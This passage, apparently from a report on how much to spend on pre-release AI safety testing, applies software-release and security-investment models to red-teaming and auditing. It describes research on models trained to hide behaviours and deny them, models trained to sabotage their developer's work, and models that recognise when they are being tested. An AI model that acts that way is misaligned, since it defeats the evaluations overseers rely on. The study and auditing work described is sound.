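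This assumes that the developer makes only one repair attempt. Majumdar and Chavan allow for repeated attempts, so if a repair fails, later tests can find the flaw again and the developer can retry. The chance of finding and fixing the flaw in a given round is then *d* × *r*, provided that failed patches don't undo earlier protection.

With the figures above, that chance is 0.0008. The first test is still worth $40,000, but the best number of tests rises to about 4,610 and the budget to $4.6 million. Spending less than $1 million more on testing reduces the remaining expected loss from $11 million to $1.25 million, so it matters a great deal whether the developer retests after a repair or assumes that the repair worked.

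#### Stopping along the way

The formula assumes the developer buys all the tests at once. A developer usually sees each result before paying for the next test, and can stop once it finds the flaw. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* studies a similar decision, when to stop searching for a hidden object. Each look costs money and may miss the object, the object may not be in any of the places the searcher can look, and there is a penalty for giving up without finding it.

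In the AI example, a developer who decides one test at a time should be willing to run about 3,740 tests. This is slightly more than in the batch, because the developer pays for the late tests only if the early ones find nothing. The average cost is about $3.6 million, slightly less than for the batch, because the developer sometimes finds the flaw early. The saving is small because there is a 95% chance that the model has no flaw to find.

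### When the rule gives a budget of zero

If *d* is 1 in 100,000, the first test prevents $400 of expected loss but costs $1,000. Each later test prevents less, so the developer should not buy any tests.

If the first of these tests isn't worth its price, no larger number is, because each additional test brings less benefit than the one before. A thousand tests would cost $1 million and avert about $398,000 in losses. In Furno's epidemic, by contrast, a large testing programme could pay for itself even when a small one did not.

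But a testing budget of zero doesn't mean the model is safe. It still has a 5% chance of a severe flaw and an expected loss of $50 million, almost five times what remains in the original example. Now suppose the tests are as good as in the original example, but the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000. The first test is worth $80, so the best budget is again zero, but the expected loss is $100,000. The two models get the same budget, although the first has 500 times the expected loss of the second.

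A developer with the dangerous model should look for a better or cheaper test, restrict the model, or not release it. If the price of the weak test fell from $1,000 to $100, the best budget would rise from zero to about $13.9 million, enough for roughly 139,000 tests. Research that makes tests cheaper can therefore justify spending far more on testing.

Running a few thousand of the weak tests anyway could give people false reassurance. If 3,690 of them found nothing, the probability of a flaw would fall only from 5% to 4.8%. The same number of clean results from the original tests would lower it to about 0.13%.

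Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar calculation for sets of test prompts. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to either one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000, and only the lower rate is acceptably safe. Getting no harmful responses to 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. If the two rates are instead one in 100 and one in 200, getting no harmful responses to 458 prompts cuts the odds tenfold.

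For a harm rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts could not halve the odds. The rates of the gravest harms, such as help with biological weapons, are "contested and largely unmeasured", so Kaur doesn't claim that these harms are that rare.

Developers can also test a model with red-team campaigns. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the one-in-1,000 case. A developer with weak tests would probably do better to pay for a few such campaigns than for more prompts, if it can find people able to run them.

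Tests can also help convince other people that a system is safe, a benefit the formula leaves out. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) considers a manufacturer that benefits from credibly showing that its product meets a safety standard. The manufacturer tends to run the most tests when it has observed a low rate of hazardous events but is still uncertain about the true rate. Under the AI formula, a promising early record would instead be a reason to test less.

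### What the formula assumes

**Independence.** The rule assumes that each test has the same chance of finding a flaw, whatever the earlier tests missed. This assumption fails when tests share a blind spot. Suppose that half of all severe flaws are invisible to every test, while each test has a 1-in-500 chance of finding any one of the others. The average chance is still 1 in 1,000, and the first test is still worth $40,000. But the best number of tests halves to about 1,840, and the remaining expected loss rises from $11 million to $30.5 million. The developer would see no difference in the first few hundred results.

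AI models can create this kind of blind spot themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass thousands of them for the same reason.

The rounds of testing don't have to be strictly independent, though. Majumdar and Chavan prove that if each round has at least a chance *ε* of finding a flaw, given everything that happened before, and the developer repairs what it finds, then the flaw survives *t* rounds with a probability of at most (1 − *ε*)^*t*. The developer therefore needs a reason to believe that the next test still has a real chance of finding the flaw after all the earlier ones have missed it.

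**The formula assumes a constant detection probability, *d*.** Testers usually find easy flaws first, so *d* may fall as testing goes on. If it falls slowly, with a 1/2 chance of finding a particular flaw in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, testers will eventually find the flaw. If the chances fall faster, from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance that testers will never find it, even with unlimited time. The formula would greatly overestimate the chance of finding such a flaw.

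The rule assumes a single flaw, but a real model may have many. Majumdar and Chavan's bound implies that if each round has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding any given flaw, about 3,000 rounds are enough to be 95% confident of removing one flaw, and about 9,900 are enough to be 95% confident of removing all of 1,000 flaws. The number of rounds grows slowly because the developer looks for all the flaws at once.

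The number of tests a developer needs also depends on how much each repair fixes. Suppose 1,000 harmful prompts exploit ten underlying weaknesses, with 100 prompts for each, and each round of testing finds one of the 1,000 prompts at random. To block them all, the developer needs about 7,500 rounds on average if each repair blocks only the prompt found, but about 29 if each repair removes the whole weakness. A developer that can make such broad repairs might gain much more from improving its repairs than from buying more tests.

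The formula is risk-neutral, so it treats a 5% chance of losing $1 billion as being as bad as a certain loss of $50 million. Many people would disagree, especially if the loss includes deaths or would bankrupt the company. A regulator could allow for this by counting the incident as ten times as bad, but in this example that raises the budget only from $3.7 million to $6.0 million. Someone very averse to catastrophe has a much stronger reason to object to the release than to ask for a few thousand more of the same tests.

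## Rules for when to stop testing software and how much to spend on computer security

Researchers developed versions of the marginal rule for software testing around 1980 and for computer security in 2002. The software rules add a way to learn from the faults found so far. The security research shows how much the best budget depends on how quickly spending reduces risk, which matters a great deal when the possible loss is very large.

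### Choosing a software release date

A software fault costs more to fix once customers have the program, but each day of testing costs money and delays sales. Chang's *A Sequential Software Release Policy* (2004) begins its history of release rules with Okumoto and Goel (1980), who chose the release date with the lowest total expected cost.

Suppose the company expects the program to have *a* faults, and each day of testing finds a share *m* of those that remain. Finding a fault before release saves *s*, and a day of testing costs *f*, including the cost of the delay. After *t* days, the expected number of faults left is *a* e^(−*mt*), so one more day saves about *a m s* e^(−*mt*). Setting this equal to *f* gives the release date:

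*t* = (1/*m*) ln(*a m s* / *f*)

This is the AI formula with days instead of tests. The possible saving from all the faults, *a s*, replaces *p r L*. If *f* is $10,000, *s* is $100,000, *m* is 0.1 and the company expects 50 faults, it should test for 39 days.

The weakness of this rule is that the company sets the date before it has seen any results. If the program really has 150 faults, about three remain on day 39, and another day of testing would cost $10,000 and save about $30,000. If it has only ten, the company should have stopped on day 23, and the last 16 days of testing cost $160,000 but save only about $80,000.

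Minimizing cost doesn't guarantee a reliable program, so Yamada and Osaki (1985) looked for the cheapest release policy that also met a reliability requirement. An AI developer likewise has to decide, separately from cost, whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Learning from the faults found so far

Dalal and Mallows (1988) estimated the number of faults from the test results instead of guessing it in advance. A short note with the same title as their paper, *When Should One Stop Testing Software?*, presents the simplest version of their rule.

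By day *t*, testers have found any given fault with probability 1 − e^(−*mt*). If they have found *k* faults, a natural estimate of the total is *k* / (1 − e^(−*mt*)), which leaves *k* / (e^(*mt*) − 1) still to find. One more day finds about a share *m* of these and saves *s* on each. The company should stop once that saving is no more than *f*, which means once:

*k* ≤ *f* (e^(*mt*) − 1) / (*m s*)

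With the same costs as before, *f* / (*m s*) equals 1, so the right-hand side is e^(0.1*t*) − 1.

| Day | Faults found | Stop if the number found is at most | Estimated faults left | Value of one more day | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 19.1 | 2.6 | $26,000 | Go on |
| 40 | 52 | 53.6 | 0.97 | $9,700 | Stop |

Finding many faults is a reason to keep testing, because it suggests that many more remain. The company stops on day 40 because it found only two faults in the last ten days.

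The program may still have faults when testing stops. At that point, the estimated number left follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of *f* / (*m s*). The mean here is one fault, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one remains. In the note's simulated example, the program had 1,250 bugs, and catching a bug early saved only a fifth of the cost of a day's testing. Under the rule, testing stopped on day 82, after 989 bugs had been found. The estimate of 261 bugs left matched the actual number. If catching each bug early had saved the full cost of a day's testing, the company should have continued until only about 52 were left.

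The company also has to estimate *m* from how the rate of discovery falls, and a mistake can be expensive. If *m* were really 0.05, finding 52 faults by day 40 would mean that about eight remained, and the company should keep testing until about day 68. The rule also assumes that testers discover faults independently and that repairs don't create new faults, although repairs often do.

Chang's own rule recalculates the release date after every failure, and the company releases the program once it has run long enough without failing. Chang applied this rule to failure records from an existing system. If testing cost 0.1 per unit of time and a failure after release cost 100,000, the company would release the program after six failures, because the seventh took much longer to appear than any before it. If testing cost a tenth as much, the company would keep testing through that gap and release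 the program only after 52 failures. The higher testing cost would therefore lead the company to release the program with at least 46 more failures to come.

Periods when testers find no faults are an even bigger problem when testing for severe AI flaws. If testers have found nothing, *k* is zero, and under Dalal and Mallows's simple rule they should stop at once. The rule is meant for programs with many faults, where the test results soon outweigh the company's prior beliefs. A developer looking for a single flaw that has a 5% chance of existing can't leave that 5% out of the calculation. These rules therefore suit common, minor faults in an AI system better than rare ones that could cause a severe incident.

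### Gordon and Loeb's ceiling on security spending

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Without new spending, an attack succeeds with probability *v*, the vulnerability. The expected loss is then *vL*, where *L* is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance of an attack. Spending *z* dollars lowers the probability that an attack succeeds from *v* to *S*. The company should keep spending until the next dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar.

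Gordon and Loeb solved this for two forms of *S*, which they called Class I and Class II:

- Class I: *S* = *v* / (*αz* + 1)^*β*
- Class II: *S* = *v*^(*αz* + 1)

In both classes, *α* measures how productive the spending is. In Class I, *β* is at least 1, and a higher value means the risk falls faster. If *L* is $400,000, *v* is 0.5, *α* is 0.00001 and *β* is 1, the expected loss is $200,000. The best budget is about $41,400 in Class I and about $47,100 in Class II.

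Class II is the exponential curve from the AI example, since each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. But that fraction shrinks towards zero as *v* approaches 1. With the same *L* and *α*, the company should spend nothing when *v* is below about 0.1, because there is little risk to remove, or above about 0.7, because removing the risk is too expensive. In Class I, the best budget is zero up to a *v* of 0.25 and rises with *v* above that.

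Gordon and Loeb give a company trying to sell one of its business units as an example of a hopeless case. So many people know about the plan that paying to keep it secret achieves almost nothing. An AI model that nearly any attacker can get help from may be similar, although its developer can also choose not to release it.

In both classes, the best budget is never more than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. The AI formula has the same ceiling. As Ebel and Mitra (2023) explain in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently proved that the ceiling holds whenever *S* is log-convex, which means that each dollar removes no larger a fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. (Lelarge's *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) also extends the model to many connected companies.)

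There is a short way to see why. Let *g* be the fraction of the remaining risk that the last dollar removes. At the best budget, the last dollar averts exactly one dollar of loss, so *g* times the remaining expected loss equals 1. Every earlier dollar removed at least the fraction *g*, so after *z* dollars the remaining expected loss is at most *vL* e^(−*gz*). That gives 1 ≤ *g vL* e^(−*gz*). Multiplying both sides by *z* gives:

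*z* ≤ *vL* × (*gz*) e^(−*gz*)

Whatever the value of *gz*, the last part is never more than 1/e, so *z* is never more than *vL*/e.

The best budget is often far below this ceiling. In *Investing in Cybersecurity*, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016) give the example of an invented company that spends in steps of $1 million. In their example, information worth $100 million with an 80% chance of a breach should get $3 million, less than 4% of its expected loss, while equally valuable information with a 20% chance of a breach should get $4 million. They assume that spending is much more productive where vulnerability is high, so the first $3 million removes nearly all of the 80% risk.

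### When a company should spend more than 37%

The ceiling can fail if a company can eliminate a risk completely. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, used a curve on which risk reaches zero once the company has spent an amount *b*:

*S* = *v* (1 − *z*/*b*)^*k*

If *k* is just above 2, the best budget can be almost 50% of the expected loss. Willemson showed that a slightly altered version of this curve meets all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions. If *k* is close to 1, which requires dropping a technical smoothness condition, the best budget can be almost 100% of the expected loss, because each dollar then averts nearly as much loss as the one before. For example, if $990,000 of steady work would eliminate $1 million of expected loss, the company should pay for nearly all of it.

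Hausken found other exceptions by assuming that early spending achieves little, later spending achieves more, and returns then fall. AI testing could easily follow this pattern if a developer has to build tools and hire specialists before it finds anything. Gordon and Loeb's result also assumes that the company already has some security in place and faces no new fixed costs.

Attackers who respond to the defence can raise the best budget much further. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the attacker sees how well the system is protected, then decides how many attempts to make. In one of their illustrations, the loss is 10, a single attempt has a 75% chance of succeeding against an undefended system, and each attempt costs the attacker 1. Under Gordon and Loeb's model, using a Class I curve with *α* and *β* equal to 1, the defender should spend about 1.7. But the attacker would then keep trying, so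 the defender does best to spend about 6.9, which makes even one attempt unprofitable. This is about four times as much, and 92% of the expected loss without any defence in Gordon and Loeb's model.

Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from their model, including those involving national or public assets, because they thought it unrealistic to assume that a decision maker facing such losses would be risk-neutral. They expected a risk-averse decision maker to spend more. The worst AI incidents are the kind of loss they excluded, so 37% is at best a rough check on an AI testing budget. A developer that wants to spend more than that should be able to explain which of these exceptions applies.

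### How fast the budget grows with the loss

On the exponential curve, the best testing budget grows with the logarithm of the incident loss. Other curves can make it grow much faster. Suppose the risk that remains after *n* tests is proportional to *n*^(−*b*). The marginal benefit is then proportional to *L* *n*^(−(1 + *b*)). Setting this equal to the price of a test makes the best number of tests proportional to:

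*L*^(1/(1 + *b*))

If *b* is 1, a loss ten times larger means 3.2 times as many tests. Gordon and Loeb's Class I follows the same law when budgets are large, with *β* in place of *b*.

The table compares the two kinds of curve. Each curve starts at a $1 billion incident with the same budget, the $3.7 million from the AI example, and the loss then increases.

| Incident loss | Exponential | *b* = 2 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 0.5 |
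|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $3.7 million | $3.7 million | $3.7 million | $3.7 million |
| $10 billion | $6.0 million | $7.9 million | $11.7 million | $17 million |
| $100 billion | $8.3 million | $17 million | $37 million | $79 million |
| $1 trillion | $10.6 million | $37 million | $117 million | $369 million |

The highest budget is less than three times the lowest for a $10 billion incident, but 35 times the lowest for a $1 trillion incident. A developer worried mainly about catastrophe therefore needs some idea of which curve its tests follow before it can set a budget.

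The difference comes from the late tests. On the exponential curve in the AI example, every 2,300 or so additional tests cut the detectable risk tenfold, so almost none remains after 10,000 tests. If *b* is 1, cutting the risk tenfold takes ten times as many tests as the developer has already run. Late tests therefore still find flaws, and they are worth paying for when the possible loss is large enough.

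Willemson pointed out that there was no reason to think either of Gordon and Loeb's classes of functions described a real security problem. Gordon and Loeb chose convenient functions that met their assumptions, so their results can't show which curve is right for AI.

### A stopping rule for image classifiers

*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the marginal rule to image classifiers, AI models that identify what a picture shows. Each test involves paying a person to label a picture, and a fault is a picture that the model gets wrong. If a label costs *c* and finding a fault is worth *v*, another label is worth buying while its chance of revealing a fault is above *c*/*v*. If a label costs $1 and finding a fault is worth $20, testing should stop when fewer than 5% of new labels reveal faults.

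AdaStop starts with the pictures for which the model's predictions are least certain, then estimates the fault rate from the latest 20 labels. In the main experiment, the model made 1,196 mistakes on 10,000 pictures. AdaStop found 945 of these mistakes before stopping at 2,348 labels. At the prices above, stopping there was worth $16,552 after costs, compared with $13,920 for labelling every picture. Across three sets of pictures and four model designs, AdaStop found between 65% and 84% of the faults while labelling between 9% and 30% of the pictures.

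It still stopped too early, probably because 20 labels are too few to measure a 5% rate. Waiting for 50 labels in a row without a fault would have found 90% of the mistakes and raised the net value to $18,272. With 20 labels, the estimate can only be a multiple of 5%, so it falls below 5% only when none of the labels has a fault. Even if the true rate were 10%, twice the break-even rate, any given set of 20 would have a 12% chance of containing no faults.

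The same problem makes AdaStop insensitive to how much a fault matters. Shen and colleagues found that every threshold from 1% to 5% gave the same stopping point, which they attributed to sharp drops in the fault rate. But with 20 labels, all of those thresholds require a run of 20 without a fault, so the rule stops at the same point whether a fault is worth $20 or $100.

A larger sample would fix this for ordinary mistakes but not for severe flaws. Observing a fault rate as low as *c*/*v* takes roughly *v*/*c* tests, and at a price of *c* each, these cost about *v*, the value of finding the flaw. In the AI example, finding the flaw is worth $800 million and a test costs $1,000, so the break-even rate is about one in 800,000, and measuring it directly would cost about $800 million. A developer has to estimate *d* in some other way, for example by planting known flaws and seeing how often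 the tests find them.

The experiments are evidence that a marginal rule can save money when faults are common, but they cover only image classifiers. Shen and colleagues also warn that the returns may not diminish steadily when faults come in clusters or attackers create the inputs.

### Using less AI instead of buying more security

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* models a company that chooses how widely to use AI systems and how much to spend on protecting them. More capable systems do more useful work, but under the model's assumptions, companies also give them more access to data and more authority to act, so a breach does more damage.

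The best amount for a company to spend on security for each unit of AI it uses is √(*λθ*) − 1, where *λ* measures how costly breaches are and *θ* is the AI's capability. If *λθ* is 1 or less, the company should spend nothing. If *λθ* is 4, the company should spend 1 per unit of AI, and if *λθ* is 16, it should spend 3.

The square root applies only to spending per unit, because a company facing larger losses also uses less AI. Suppose *θ* is 1 and the company's readiness to benefit from AI is 3. Raising *λ* from 3 to 3.9 cuts the best amount of AI from 1.54 to 1.05, and total security spending falls from 1.12 to 1.02. A larger possible loss can therefore lead to a smaller security budget. An AI developer would do the equivalent if it responded to a higher risk by releasing the model to fewer users or with fewer tools, and then spent less on testing.

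This result is theoretical, and the model behind it assumes that more capable systems get more access. Surveys show that many companies give AI agents more privileges than they need, but they don't establish that more capable systems get more. If a company limits each system's access to what its task requires, the case for using less AI as it becomes more capable weakens or disappears.

### Finding flaws early or repairing them later

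A developer can also spend money to respond faster when something goes wrong. Majumdar and Chavan compare this with finding flaws early. In their model, the expected loss is the chance that an attacker gets in first, times the average time until repair, times the loss per unit of time.

In one of their examples, the attacker initially succeeds half the time, repair takes one unit of time on average, and each unit of that time costs the defender 8, so the expected loss is 4. Raising the discovery rate by one costs 1.5, and raising the repair rate by one costs 2. The defender does best to raise the discovery rate from 1 to 1.09 and the repair rate from 1 to 1.63. This costs about 1.4, 90% of it for repair, and reduces the expected loss to about 1.6.

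Repair gets most of the money because, at the starting point, a small increase in the repair rate prevents three times as much loss as the same increase in the discovery rate. Faster repair shortens each incident and makes attacks less rewarding, so the attacker searches less and succeeds only a third of the time.

If repair then becomes slightly cheaper, the defender should buy more of it and cut back on discovery. The chance of a successful attack stays the same, but each attack ends sooner. When attacks cost the attacker very little, the defender may do best to spend all of the extra money on repair. In one such case, the defender's total cost, including losses, is 4.10 if it can buy faster repair and 6.57 if it can buy only discovery.

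Majumdar and Chavan chose these figures for illustration rather than fitting them to attack data. Their simulations agree closely with their formulas, but the simulated events come from the same model, so the simulations test the mathematics and not whether real attackers behave this way.

The case for repair also depends heavily on the assumption that harm builds up steadily over time. That assumption is reasonable for an AI agent that leaks customer records until someone stops it. It fits poorly when a model gives someone the missing step for making a biological weapon, because the harm may already be unavoidable by the time anyone notices. Repair could stop the next person from getting the same help, but only a test before release could have prevented the first case.

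## How much risk one more test removes

The value of one more test depends on the detection probability, *d*, and the repair probability, *r*, which were 1 in 1,000 and 80% in the worked example. A real developer has to estimate both, and often its only evidence about *d* is a long run of tests that found nothing.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model responds harmfully to a share *q* of prompts. The chance that it responds harmlessly to all *n* independent prompts is (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 3/*n*, that chance is about 5%, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. After *n* tests without a failure, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

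After 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the rate of harmful responses is 1 in 1,000. If the model answered a million similar prompts a day, up to 1,000 harmful responses a day would still be consistent with that result. Halving the limit requires doubling the total number of clean tests, so another 3,000 lower it to 1 in 2,000, and 6,000 more lower it to 1 in 4,000.

The rule assumes that the prompts are independent, but test writers often make many prompts from a few templates. Kaur gives a standard correction. If each template has 25 variants and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the prompts provide only about 29% as much information as independent ones. A set of 520 prompts is then equivalent to about 153 independent prompts, and the limit after a clean run rises from about 1 in 174 to about 1 in 51.

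The test prompts also have to resemble the ones the model will receive. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The test prompts may still resemble real attacks, which matter more for severe incidents, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

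### How many clean tests a release needs

Kaur also works out how much clean testing would justify a release. If the loss from releasing an unsafe model is 100 times the loss from needlessly delaying an acceptable one, the developer should release the model only when the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1 to 100. If the odds start out even, the clean tests have to reduce them by a factor of 100.

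The number of tests needed depends on what the unsafe model is compared with. The middle column gives Kaur's figures, which compare it with a model half as harmful. The last column uses the same formula to compare the unsafe model with one that never fails.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Clean tests needed if the acceptable model is half as harmful | Clean tests needed if the acceptable model is harmless |
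|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 46,050 |

The first comparison needs twice as many tests because a model that is half as harmful would also fail sometimes, so a run with no failures is weaker evidence for it. The last column is the better guide for a severe flaw that is either present or absent.

The number of tests needed also depends on the starting odds. In the worked example, the probability of a flaw is 5%, so the odds start at 1 to 19 and have to fall only about fivefold to reach 1 to 100. With *d* at 1 in 1,000, that takes about 1,660 clean tests. The marginal rule gives a higher number, about 3,690, because each test is still worth several times its price when the odds reach 1 to 100.

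All these figures depend on the harm rate in the first column, which the developer has to assume. Kaur therefore recommends also running the tests on a positive control, a model known to have the flaw.

### Detection rates for planted flaws

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*. They trained each one to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about the behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

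The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target model. The best extra tool raised this to 58%. This tool used another AI model to write many varied texts for the target to continue.

Five runs would find 89% of the flaws if every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, but the chance varied a great deal from flaw to flaw. The investigator, using only chat, identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. A second run therefore adds a good deal when looking for deference, but almost nothing for the animal welfare behaviour.

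The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the flaw. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but it did little better than chatting with the model when the behaviour came from example conversations followed by the stronger training against confessing. A developer that measures *d* on planted flaws could easily overestimate it for a flaw that arose by itself.

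Detection also depends on who reads the results. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. A human researcher using these results correctly identified all five models within two hours, but the agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged the evidence in individual conversations, then lost it when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. Another 2,000 conversations would probably have helped less than having someone read the worst 50. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so this was a fairly easy case.

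### Why later tests find less

As testers find the easy flaws, *d* falls at a rate that depends on how much the flaws differ in how easy they are to find. Suppose a severe flaw is equally likely to be one of five kinds, which a single test reveals with a chance of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The table compares the detection curve for this mixture with the one from the worked example.

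| Tests | Chance of having found the flaw if *d* is always 1 in 1,000 | Chance of having found the flaw in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 15% |
| 100 | 10% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 55% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 75% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 93% |

In the mixture, each tenfold increase in testing adds about 20 percentage points. The early tests find much more than in the worked example, but much more also remains unfound after the late ones.

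With the other figures from the worked example, the best number of tests for the mixture is about 3,160, not far from the original 3,690, but the remaining expected loss is about $24 million instead of $11 million. When flaws vary this much, the budget grows almost in proportion to the loss from an incident. If the incident would cost $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the best number of tests rises to about 29,800, compared with about 6,000 on the original curve.

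Software engineers have measured curves like this in fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) tested nearly 300 programs using more than four years of processor time. Finding the same bugs in half the time took twice as many machines. But finding one more bug in the original time could also take twice as many machines, and two more could take four times as many.

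Böhme and Falk calculated the effect of extra machines by speeding up their recorded runs, assuming that coordinating the machines added no overhead. *UltraFuzz* (2020) reported experiments in which well-coordinated machines sped up the search by more than in proportion to their number, even with that overhead included. Each further bug could therefore take fewer extra machines than Böhme and Falk's law implies, but late bugs would still be harder to find than early ones.

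A developer also can't safely predict the rest of the curve from its early part. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* explains that if a program has some common bugs and some very rare ones, the curve appears to level off once the common bugs run out. The rare bugs have no visible effect until testing has gone on long enough to start finding them. In the mixture above, removing the two rarest kinds of flaw would barely change the curve over the first 100 tests.

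Changing the kind of test can help more than running the same one for longer. Microsoft's data scientist describes sophisticated fuzzers that ran for millions of rounds until they seemed to have found every bug. Someone then wrote a new fuzzer in five lines of code, and it found many more. The article concludes that 12 different fuzzers running for a month should beat one running for a year. This is a judgement from experience, but *AuditBench* reports a similar result. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator identified the tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs when it was given conversations from Petri, a separate automated testing agent, compared with 17 without them. It did worse on animal welfare, succeeding in 37 runs instead of 60.

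Majumdar and Chavan show how to combine different sources of findings, such as automated tests, red teams and incidents after release. Each round has some chance of finding and fixing a flaw that survived every earlier round. If these chances add up to 3, the flaw has at most a 5% chance of surviving every round. This extends the rule of three to rounds with unequal chances.

### Measured curves for language models

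In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small language models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely response, but gave at least one harmful response to 74% when they sampled 10,000 responses per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Two of the models swapped places in the safety ranking after about 1,000 responses per request, so a developer that compared only their most likely responses could have picked the less safe one.

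Angell and colleagues also reduced the number of responses needed to estimate how often a model responds harmfully. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common. To correct for this, they weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They could estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, which a developer has but an outside tester may not.

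Testers can also forecast rare failures from less rare ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each prompt's probability of producing a harmful response, then looked at how the highest probability rose as they tried more prompts. They found that −ln *Q* falls roughly as a power of *n*, where *Q* is the highest probability among *n* prompts.

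For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful response 1 time in 10,000, and the worst of 1,000 prompts does so 1 time in 1,000. The logarithm falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a drop of a quarter. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 prompts will produce a harmful response about 1 time in 180, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 time in 50.

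When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a model with no failures in testing will still fail in wide use, but too rough to set *d* for a budget. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt.

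In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts against real use at OpenAI. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For kinds whose rate later changed by at least half, this simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts.

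The simulation did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, mainly because many rates of misbehavior hardly changed between the two. It is also a poor way to look for very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of including one.

### One long attempt or many short ones

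A test of an AI agent's abilities also has to limit how long the agent may work, usually by capping the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found that recent models could make use of limits 10 to 50 times larger than usual in hacking tests. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI says that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million.

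For the same number of tokens, a developer could run 25 attempts of 2 million each. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of solving any given task, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, much better than 30%. But a 5% success rate could also mean that the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others within 2 million tokens, in which case the 25 attempts would still solve only 5% of the tasks.

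Short attempts can be useless for the hardest tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens, so *d* for a shorter test was effectively zero. AISI also estimates that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% chance of completing a hacking task that takes a human about two hours. With a limit of 50 million tokens, they have the same chance on a task that takes about 14 hours.

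Longer attempts help most when the agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports a similar ceiling for agents that train other models. On harder tasks, the agents used extra tokens to refine their first strategy but didn't find a better one. A developer can check whether its token limit is too low by plotting successes against tokens to see if the curve is still rising at the limit. Longer attempts cost more, but a few of them may find an ability that thousands of short ones would miss.

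### Systems that recognise tests

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode during them. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the cheating. An AI model that behaves differently in tests than in use creates the same problem.

Many models can tell when they are in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large companies did best.

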